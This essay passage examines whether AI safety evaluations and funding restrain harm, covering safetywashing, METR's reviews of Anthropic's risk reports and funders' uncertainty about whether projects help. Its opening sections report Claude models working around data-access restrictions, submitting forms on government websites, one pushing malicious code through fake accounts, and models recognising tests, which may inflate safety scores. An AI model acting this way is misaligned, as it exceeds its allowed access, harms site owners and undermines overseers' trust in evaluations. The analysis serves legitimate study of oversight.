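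In October, Anthropic reported some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Some of them happened during ordinary work inside the company rather than during testing.

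This kind of damage is the easiest of the four harms to prevent. AISI now requires a positive reason for giving a model internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). But these restrictions make tests less realistic. AISI originally allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model may more easily recognise a closed environment as a test.

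### Do safety tests measure safety?

A test that goes as planned can also mislead a company. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) investigated whether popular safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise the rise in its safety scores, although any larger model would have scored better.

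The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which served as the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They scored each safety test so that a higher result meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

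| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
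| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety tests in the table correlated with general ability at least as strongly as a typical capability test did. In the last two results, more capable models behaved worse. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tended to rise with capability, unlike scores on tests of how it behaves, but Ren and colleagues advise against relying on that pattern without measuring each test's correlation.

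The choice of formula can also matter, even for calibration, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. On the same questions, one common measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score improves when a model answers more questions correctly, as well as when its confidence better matches its accuracy. This makes it misleading for comparing different models, though it can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on a single model.

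With only 26 models, the mid-range correlations are imprecise. The true correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to above 60%. The highest correlations are much more certain. A high correlation means that developers would probably have improved the property anyway while pursuing capability, so a safety funder changes little by paying for the improvement. The property can still be important, since a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer in that respect.

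Evidence from newer models complicates the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of behavioural tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's responses often included statements that it was being tested. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote of the tests that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations. When researchers replayed the AISI incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the difference.

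If more capable models are better at recognising tests, scores on tests of behaviour could start to rise with capability even when the models are no safer. The tests that looked least vulnerable to safetywashing in 2024 would then have the same problem as the others.

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misconduct as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. In a simulated version that it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for real situations.

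An imperfect test can reduce or increase danger, depending on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose that ten of 100 models are dangerous and a test identifies seven of them. If a company would otherwise have released all 100 without special safeguards, using the test cuts the number of dangerous models it releases that way from ten to three. If the company would have put safeguards on all 100, and now uses them only on models that fail the test, that number rises from zero to three.

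### Decisions that evaluations changed

In the clearest case of evaluations leading to safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues describe, companies added safeguards in 2025 because inconclusive tests had failed to rule out a danger involving biological weapons. When companies add safeguards unless a test rules out the danger, a poor test leads to unnecessary precautions. If they waited for a test to prove the danger, a poor test would leave them without safeguards they needed.

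Safeguards also have to keep working after the test that prompted them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Test results have reached governments too. AISI is part of the British government, and Anthropic briefed the White House about the cases involving official websites. IANS reports that the White House responded to the disclosures by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

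In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low". The company cited the recent security incidents as the reason, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

Most of the other documented changes concern testing itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new filter that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company has also added tests based on the incidents and set conditions for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. These changes are sensible, but they mostly repair problems that testing had created or failed to find, and none of them kept a model off the market.

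### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of companies' safety claims give better evidence that evaluators can expose weak arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later revised its review to cover changes it expected in the public version of Anthropic's report (METR, 2026). So the reviewers seem to have influenced what the company was willing to say, though a better-argued report doesn't by itself make a model safer.

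Another review, in October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

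Relying on a model's limited capability is uncomfortable because tests are becoming less able to measure capability. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to conclude this, some of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's own best tests of this kind have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between its strongest models.

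By November, METR was less comfortable with one of Anthropic's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Such a threshold can't restrain a developer if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

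The reviewers also depend on the company they review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A company that didn't want criticism could refuse such a review, so these agreements are most likely at companies with the least need for them.

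### Comparing the harms with the benefits

The direct damage from tests in 2026 was small compared with what evaluations are supposed to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards prompted by testing reduce the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.09%. This would save 100 lives a year on average, which easily outweighs some stolen data and deleted records. But nobody has observed an attack that these safeguards prevented, so the benefit is only an estimate.

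Benchmarks also seem to have little effect on timelines. If FrontierMath had made the whole field 1% faster from its announcement until September 2026, it would have brought powerful AI about a week closer. There is no evidence that its effect was anywhere near that large.

False comfort is different because it affects the risk of the same catastrophes that the tests are meant to prevent. If companies dropped precautions because of good test results, and this raised the yearly chance of the attack by 0.01 percentage points, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit in the example. There is strong evidence that tests can mislead, but much less on whether misleading results have changed what companies release.

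Measuring whether an evaluation restrains a company requires knowing what the company would have done without it. A company could help by writing down, before each evaluation, what it plans to do without a result and after each possible result. If it would release the model on the same day with the same safeguards in every case, the evaluation is not restraining it.

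## Do funders and researchers in fact give sign too much weight?

The complaint that people in the field worry too much about doing harm is partly a claim about how they behave. It is correct if funders reject good projects, or researchers abandon them, because they overestimate the chance of harm. The best evidence would be the applications that funders rejected and their reasons, but funders rarely publish either. The available evidence is a survey, remarks by grantmakers, published criteria and a few accounts from people who held work back. Most of it shows that people discuss sign, but much less shows that they decide who gets money on that basis.

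### What alignment researchers think

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes two statements that respondents rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." The other was that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

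Respondents generally disagreed with both. AE Studio also asked them to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer, and they wrongly expected their colleagues to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

This gap suggests that some researchers may be more cautious than they think is right. They might withhold a result they would be happy to publish because they fear what colleagues would think, although most of those colleagues would be happy to publish it too. If this is common, researchers give sign more weight in practice than they think it deserves. But AE Studio asked about opinions, and nobody has compared the answers with what the respondents published or withheld.

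The wording of the first statement also limits what the answers can show, because "some probability" includes even a 0.1% chance. A researcher who would refuse any project with a 10% chance of noticeably speeding up AI could still disagree with the statement. Neither statement mentions how much good the research would do, so the answers don't show how respondents weigh sign against magnitude.

Berg and colleagues think respondents disagreed because capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research is unlikely to add much to it. This is close to Christiano's argument about shares of progress, but it is the surveyors' guess about the respondents' reasons. Respondents seemed concerned about the speed of AI development, since roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing it.

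AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, although 18% were helping to lead an alignment organisation. If the most cautious researchers tended not to take part, the respondents' predictions about the community could be closer to the truth than their own answers. The respondents also had some interest in the result, because critics have accused the directions they found most promising, evaluations and interpretability, of speeding up AI.

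Respondents predicted quite accurately which research directions the field would favour, so they weren't simply bad at guessing what their colleagues thought. Their other large mistake was to think that their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within five years, when most did not. In both cases they overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were.

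AE Studio found something similar when it surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks as the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, and global health and animal welfare did better. The predictions were closer to where the largest funders were putting their money than to the community's own opinions.

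One explanation for all three mistakes is that people judge a community by its most vocal members and biggest donors, who may not be typical. If so, those who complain that alignment researchers are too cautious may be overestimating how cautious the others are.

Alignment researchers also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a trait that involves sensitivity to negative emotion. Berg and colleagues suggest that this could discourage bold and risky work, which fits the psychological explanations in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. This is weak evidence, because respondents also scored higher on openness and a personality test is a poor guide to how someone would judge a grant. All of these answers are also more than two years old, and the arguments about whether alignment research sped up AI have since become much more prominent.

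### What grantmakers say

Grantmakers' remarks are less systematic than a survey, but they come from people who decide where money goes. In an online discussion of his investment in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn wrote that "sign uncertainty sucks" and called it a recurring topic in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates.

He contrasted this with venture capital, where he couldn't remember anyone worrying that a start-up would be net-negative, except in AI. He thinks investors and technologists tend to dismiss the risk from AI mainly because they are so used to start-ups being good for the world that they can't treat AI as an exception. At an event in San Francisco, he heard leading technology executives say they wanted to create lots of externalities, as if externalities could only be good.

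Tallinn's comparison is good evidence that AI safety funders think about sign more than investors do. But investors are a low standard, and the comparison doesn't show that debates about sign change any grants. Funders may keep debating a project's sign because they can't settle it, and then fund the project anyway.

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund gave a fuller account in 2023. The fund was raising money at the time and had about $3.3 million in new funding, including matching money from Open Philanthropy (Linch, 2023). When a reader raised the risk that the fund's projects were net-negative, the grantmaker replied, in a personal capacity, that nobody could honestly promise they weren't. The grantmaker doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of being good for it. The most obvious danger was advancing capabilities more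 than safety.

The grantmaker thought the fund was more careful about this danger than most similar funders. But its main aim was to do good, so it would probably screen out capabilities externalities less strictly than a well-informed donor who cared only about avoiding them. The grantmaker had raised concerns about some grants, but possibly never about capabilities. The concerns were more often about how people treated each other or about their professional integrity, partly because colleagues with more technical knowledge evaluated most of the alignment grants.

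If the chance of doing good is about 60%, knowing the sign of a project is very valuable. In the earlier model, with σ at 2, a funder who backs the largest tenth of projects without knowing their signs does about 1.5 units of good per project. Learning the signs would raise this to about 5.1. A funder in that position has good reason to put a lot of effort into working out the signs, provided the effort reveals anything. The grantmaker warned readers not to rely on the exact probabilities, and thought that even after ten years of reflection the true figure might be anywhere from barely above 50% to about 90%.

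One reader was surprised by such low numbers, because most effective altruists they knew seemed almost 100% confident that their work was good for the long-term future. Someone else doubted this, and suggested that these people were confident that their work was a good bet, not that it would turn out well. People who sound certain may therefore have thought about sign and decided that further thought wouldn't help. If some of them never thought about it, they are giving sign too little weight.

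The clearest case in which sign changed what a funder paid for comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project for its effect on the long-term future, he concluded it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he ended up funding almost only work that creates knowledge or trains people.

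Someone new to AI governance guessed that most people in the field were more optimistic than Muehlhauser. Another thought he was mainly talking about governance, and that technical safety research was much less likely to backfire. Both points make it risky to apply his odds to alignment research. But he worked for by far the largest funder and was describing his own decisions, so his remark deserves more weight than a general statement of concern.

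Paying for training also has an uncertain sign. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker mentioned that some grantees later take jobs at companies such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which many people on LessWrong consider harmful. In another discussion, one participant thought it plausible, though not obvious, that efforts to recruit and train people had done more harm than good if their results include the leading AI companies. The participant added that anyone who counts harms so broadly should also count benefits broadly, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously. Paying for training may only postpone the question of sign until the trainees choose their jobs.

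### What funders ask for

Published criteria show what funders want applicants and donors to know about their priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 appeal, *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, lists quick support for "weirder" projects with potentially high impact among the fund's purposes. The announcement of its successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, describes a fund that expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) also describes its approach as hits-based giving, and lets its evaluators judge which projects could be hits.

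| Funder | Size of the effect | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Looks for projects whose partial success would be very valuable | The worst case should be "acceptable" |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed in 2026) | Looked for unusual projects with high potential | Individual grantmakers raised concerns |
| Transformative AI Fund | Relies on a few very large successes | Launch announcement does not discuss harmful projects |
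| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant different amounts | Evaluators use their own judgement |

In writing, then, these funders emphasise size more than sign, but this is weak evidence of how they make decisions. Telling applicants not to propose anything harmful would achieve little, because hardly any of them think their own projects are harmful, and a funder can check for harm without saying so.

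The Transformative AI Fund's description of failure is more informative. It presents the typical bad outcome as a grant that returns nothing, which is the start-up investor's view that Kulveit criticised. The fund's grants will usually be below $150,000, but the early work on RLHF was also a small project, so a small grant doesn't guarantee that any harm will be small.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for proposals requires grantees, by default, to release their intellectual property openly, including software. This rule matters more for capabilities externalities than any general criterion, and it is nearly the reverse of MIRI's nondisclosure policy. The fund allows exceptions, such as for tamper-detection designs that might work less well if everyone could study them. A grantee who made a discovery that could speed up AI would presumably have to ask for an exception.

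The Survival and Flourishing Fund can still give sign a lot of weight through the evaluators it picks. It announced that its 2025 evaluators included Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who have both urged people worried about AI not to help advance it. Different evaluators could reach very different decisions under the same written rules.

Evaluators also have little time for either question. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, describes a request to score interest in 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. The evaluator read none of the applications in full and reports that colleagues often worked from AI-generated summaries.

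The fund's software does make evaluators think about magnitude. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do, and the software uses the curves to calculate the grant. One experienced evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The evaluator raised some of the curves after a single conversation in which the essay's author objected, so these estimates of magnitude were not very firm.

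The author complains about buggy software, inexperienced evaluators and slow decisions, but not about too much or too little attention to harm. The nearest complaint is that the fund may be badly set up to handle adverse selection, which happens when a funder mostly receives proposals that better-informed funders have already rejected for good reasons.

### Caution for other reasons

A funder may also avoid bold projects for reasons unrelated to their effect on AI risk. Caleb Parikh, who argued that few projects could do much harm, led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that many of the grants its managers had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Some went to individuals or for-profit companies, others supported work close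 to politics, and some also threatened the charity's reputation. Over time, the fund's lead began to rule out grants because of the trouble they would cause the charity.

The grantmaker who wrote in 2023 gave a similar account, recalling a few promising grants that the fund couldn't make for legal or public-relations reasons. The fund feared a lawsuit or a scandal, which can follow even from a project that makes AI much safer. An outsider who saw the fund pass over these grants might wrongly conclude that it was too afraid of doing harm.

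The announcement of the fund's closure also suggests why grantmakers might neglect magnitude for reasons other than fear. Full-time grantmakers rarely know any one area deeply, so they find it hard to become convinced that an overlooked or unfashionable idea is extremely promising. To solve this problem, they would need more technical knowledge, or more help from people who have it, rather than less worry about sign.

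### Restraint that earns no credit

Jan Kulveit gives the strongest testimony that sign gets too little weight. In a 2026 comment on *What just happened?*, he described a retreat that his research group, ACS, held in early 2023. The participants discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write down intermediate thoughts, as people do with pen and paper. They also discussed harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. They thought they understood why models were bad at such tasks and what would help.

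They thought these were easy ways to advance capabilities, so they published nothing about them and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says that a person gets "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks a version of ACS that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members richer and better known. The real ACS had trouble keeping staff and finding money.

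This is one group's account of itself, and funders may have had other reasons to hesitate over such theoretical research. The group's silence may also have made little difference, since other people developed the same ideas and AI companies now use them routinely. But the problem Kulveit describes doesn't depend on whether these ideas mattered, because funders can't see the papers a group decides not to write.

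Suppose a group could do either research worth 10 units to safety that also does 12 units of harm by speeding up AI, or research worth 3 units with no side effects. The second option is better by 5 units. A funder who sees only the safety results will prefer the first, even if they care about sign. Researchers who want to keep their jobs will learn to prefer it too.

Kulveit made a related point about reputation. People admire Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *Counterproductive Altruism*, for leaving OpenAI on principle and warning the public about AI. Kulveit suggests that someone with even more foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and that hardly anyone would have heard of that person.

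One participant, who could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, replied that people who keep the danger in mind should find such sacrifices easy and would gladly accept a funding shortage to avoid speeding up human extinction. Kulveit thinks he and perhaps a few dozen people he knows can think this way without harming themselves. He expects most others to adjust their beliefs until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful, so he would rather fix the incentives than ask for self-sacrifice. Ngo answered that he was mainly writing for people who could become leaders, because a few good examples would make restraint easier for everyone else.

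MIRI's secrecy and Janus's silence about chain-of-thought prompting show that some researchers give sign a great deal of weight. Ngo observes that the people with the fewest resources made these sacrifices. Those with the most resources had more to lose by holding back, and their choices affected AI development far more. Independent researchers could therefore be too cautious while large companies are not cautious enough, and an average for the whole field would hide both problems.

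The balance may also change over time. When Kulveit first compared altruistic projects with start-ups, a reader said that people already gave this kind of harm too much weight. One person replied that attitudes had swung like a pendulum. At first, people wanted to bring in newcomers and start as many projects as possible. Others then warned of the dangers, but their warnings became a simple rule against starting projects, and the community lost some valuable work as a result. By the time of the discussion, attitudes were swinging back towards new projects. Another person agreed that harm might once have been given too much weight, but thought that many people now gave it too little.

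Nobody in that discussion measured these swings, but they are a reason not to assume that an old complaint still applies. Christiano's comments date from 2021 and *I Would Have Solved Alignment* from 2023. In 2026, the Transformative AI Fund is encouraging people to found organisations because it expects a wave of AI money and too few places to spend it, which looks more like the early enthusiasm than the later caution.

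### Rejected grants

Finding out whether a funder worries too much about harm would require examining the projects it rejected on those grounds. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 80 would each do one unit of good and 20 would each do one unit of harm, and it judges the sign correctly 80% of the time. It approves 64 good projects and four harmful ones, and rejects 16 of each. The approved projects do a net 60 units of good, the same as funding all 100 would have done, so the funder gained only the money it saved by screening.

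| How often the funder judges the sign correctly | Net good with screening | Net good from funding everything | Share of approved projects that do good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 60 | 90% |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 94% |
| 90% | 70 | 60 | 97% |

Outsiders can see only the approved projects, which look excellent in all three cases. Unless the funder in the first row has a better use for the money, it should stop rejecting projects as harmful, but outsiders could not tell this from its public record.

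Real records are even less informative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback to applicants it turns down, and it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former chair of that fund describes pushing it to stop requiring public reports on its grants. Privacy can encourage people with sensitive projects to apply, but it makes the fund harder to assess. The grantmaker who wrote in 2023 said the fund had not tracked harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this.

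Even a complete list of rejected proposals would be hard to interpret without the reasons for each decision. One critic of Open Philanthropy listed many groups and researchers that, in the critic's view, could not get its funding. For one of them, Christiano's non-profit the Alignment Research Center, the critic blamed a conflict of interest between Christiano and someone at the funder, which nobody could have guessed from the rejection alone. A list of rejections would also omit projects that people never proposed because they expected a refusal or were afraid of doing harm.

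Funders could settle part of the question without identifying any applicant. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. If it also reported how many proposals it rejected mainly because they might do harm, readers would know how often sign decides the outcome. To learn whether those rejections were mistakes, the fund would have to follow up on the projects that got funding elsewhere.

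## How can anyone choose when the sign itself is unclear?

Even if funders published their reasons for rejecting grants, they would still need a way to judge whether a project will do harm, and some experienced people doubt that anyone can do this well. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked whether someone with a well-defined AI safety project could be at least 60% confident that it would help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, tends to think they are "worse than 51/49". He expects the figure to get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount, as people learn more about the considerations on each side.

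He described several ways that alignment research could do harm. A promising method might draw people away from another that would have worked. It might lead people to think the problem was closer to being solved than it was, or let a small group control its AI systems well enough to seize power. A good researcher might also annoy the wrong person at the wrong time.

The odds that work helps rather than harms depend on how ambitious its goal is. Wiblin thought that, over the next few decades, work on interpretability or security was perhaps 60% likely to help if it had any effect. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for a narrower goal. But most people who go into AI safety want to improve the whole long-run future, and he thinks the huge uncertainty about sign partly offsets the size of what they could achieve. He would say the same of malaria bednets if people judged them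 by their effects on all future generations. He still considers AI probably the most important cause, but doubts that it is several orders of magnitude more important than the others.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, paraphrases Karnofsky as seeing a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. The full quotation in the post's footnote doesn't support this. He called 51 to 49 too optimistic, and the smaller number in Wiblin's question included projects with no effect as well as harmful ones. Wiblin also said that nearly all of this work probably won't matter. If 90% of projects have no effect and the rest split 51 to 49, a project has a 5.1% chance of doing good and a 4.9% chance of doing harm.

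Even when the odds for one project are this close to even, the odds for a whole field can be much better. When Wiblin suggested that doubling all AI safety work must be more than 51% likely to help, Karnofsky agreed, because random errors matter less as the number of projects grows. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. If the outcomes are independent, 101 projects have about a 58% chance of doing good overall, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. But if every project relies on the same assumption, for example that slower AI progress is good, funding more of them doesn't improve the odds.

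### Ways for safety work to backfire

In June 2026 someone who had been struck by Karnofsky's remark posted an online list of ways that AI safety work could do harm. The list was not meant to be complete and included only risks that its author took seriously. They work through four main mechanisms:

- Safety work can speed up AI, through technical discoveries, training programmes, funding or publicity.
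- People can react badly to it. Activism may turn them against the cause, and weak research may give them a false sense of security. The field itself may become less honest and thoughtful as it grows.
- It can change who holds power. Putting AI under fewer people's control makes authoritarian rule more likely, while spreading control makes misuse more likely. Bad policies could also increase the risk of war between great powers. And preventing AI from taking over could make it easier for a person to do so, which might be worse.
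- It can affect the AI systems themselves. Attempts to control them might make them hostile. If their welfare matters morally, controlling them could also cause great suffering.

A reader added that future life might contain so much suffering that helping humanity survive would be bad.

The list gives no probabilities, so it can't show that the overall odds are close to even. Many of the entries also have a matching benefit. Publicity can bring in cautious people as well as investors, and research can expose false confidence as well as create it. The entries about power are harder because the list includes both concentrating control and spreading it. Technical researchers can't leave this problem to people who work on policy because, as Karnofsky pointed out, alignment results also affect policy by changing how solvable alignment looks.

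### Cluelessness

Philosophers were discussing this kind of uncertainty before most of today's AI safety research existed. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that people can't judge actions by their total consequences, because nearly all of those consequences are impossible to foresee. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This looks like a good deed, but she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Even small actions affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so their unforeseen effects can be far larger than the visible ones.

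Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such cases don't make decisions harder. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. Because we have no reason to think either is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out and we can decide based on the visible benefit. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. Christiano's point about unforeseeable effects rests on the same idea.

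Complex cluelessness is more troubling because it arises when people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children with bednets may also change population growth and the economy in ways that could be good or bad for later generations. An interpretability tool might help researchers catch a deceptive model and also help companies build stronger models. These effects differ in cause and size, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

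In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argued that uncertainty about indirect effects threatens many of the rankings that effective altruists rely on. For instance, he thinks that once we count indirect effects, we may have no grounds for saying whether paying for bednets does more good than paying for a sick child's wish, even though the answer might seem obvious.

### Odds near one half and no odds at all

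Someone who thinks a project has a 50% chance of doing good is in a different position from someone who can't give a probability. If a project will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the chance of each is exactly 50%, its expected value is zero, so any small extra benefit makes it worth doing. But if every probability of good from 40% to 60% seems equally defensible, the expected value ranges from −2 to +2. An extra benefit of 0.1 moves that range to between −1.9 and +2.1, so it is still unclear whether the project is worth doing.

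*Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* distinguishes equally good options from incomparable ones by considering a slight improvement to one of them. The improvement makes that option better than the other if the two were equally good, but may not if they were incomparable.

Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, a standard way of choosing under this kind of uncertainty. It permits any option unless some alternative is better on every probability that seems defensible. In the example, the rule permits either doing the project or not doing it. If the defensible range were 52% to 70%, the expected value would be between +0.4 and +4, and the rule would require doing the project.

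Karnofsky's odds and cluelessness sound alike but can lead to opposite decisions. Someone who is confident that the odds are even slightly better than one half has a reason to act, and a strong one if the stakes are enormous. Cluelessness gives them no such reason, however high the stakes, because higher stakes also increase the possible harm.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that people who want to help everyone impartially really are clueless. The centre is a research group that tries to prevent "s-risks", meaning future suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

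1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to think that an ideally rational version of ourselves would expect it to have better total consequences. A rule of thumb is not enough.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say which action this ideal version of ourselves would prefer.
3. Our understanding is that coarse, partly because many of the possible consequences have never occurred to us.

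He concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. People can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate, so this doesn't mean that nothing matters.

One objection is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one new consequence changes what we should expect of those we haven't discovered, so we have no reason to assume an exact balance. The reply is right, but it doesn't show that the imbalance is large enough to outweigh the known consequences.

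Another objection is that our guesses need only be slightly better than chance. People forecast some events over the next few years reasonably well, and perhaps a little of this skill carries over to the distant future. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but he points out that nobody has tested guesses about total consequences, and that the possibilities people think of may be a biased sample.

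Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve vague models and unforeseen outcomes, yet we don't consider ourselves clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we usually understand the mechanisms better and have seen similar choices work out. He adds that effective altruists have a history of discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

Economists and philosophers also warn that someone who can't compare their options might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. For example, a funder who can't compare a grant for interpretability with a grant for policy research might swap the interpretability grant for the policy grant, then swap that for a slightly worse interpretability grant. Neither swap looks like a mistake, but the funder ends up with a worse grant than they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people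 should ignore their earlier choices when making later ones, which he finds less plausible than his own first premise. A funder who remembers the original grant can refuse the second swap.

The third premise bears most directly on AI safety. It is plausible for someone who cares about everything that will ever happen, but much less so for someone who wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. That person still faces difficult questions about sign, but evidence about companies, governments and current AI systems can help answer them.

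*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people can't rank strategies by their total effects. A 2026 essay contest invited critiques of this argument and attracted 76 essays (*Results cluelessness critiques competition*). One winner argued that funders could at least rule out any option that isn't best under any defensible probability. The judges replied that being best under a single probability is a very weak recommendation. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view and terrible on another.

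The judges (Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton) awarded the main prizes but withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. All three had written in support of some version of the problem, so their verdict is not very strong evidence that the argument is sound.

### Why Jesse Clifton stepped down

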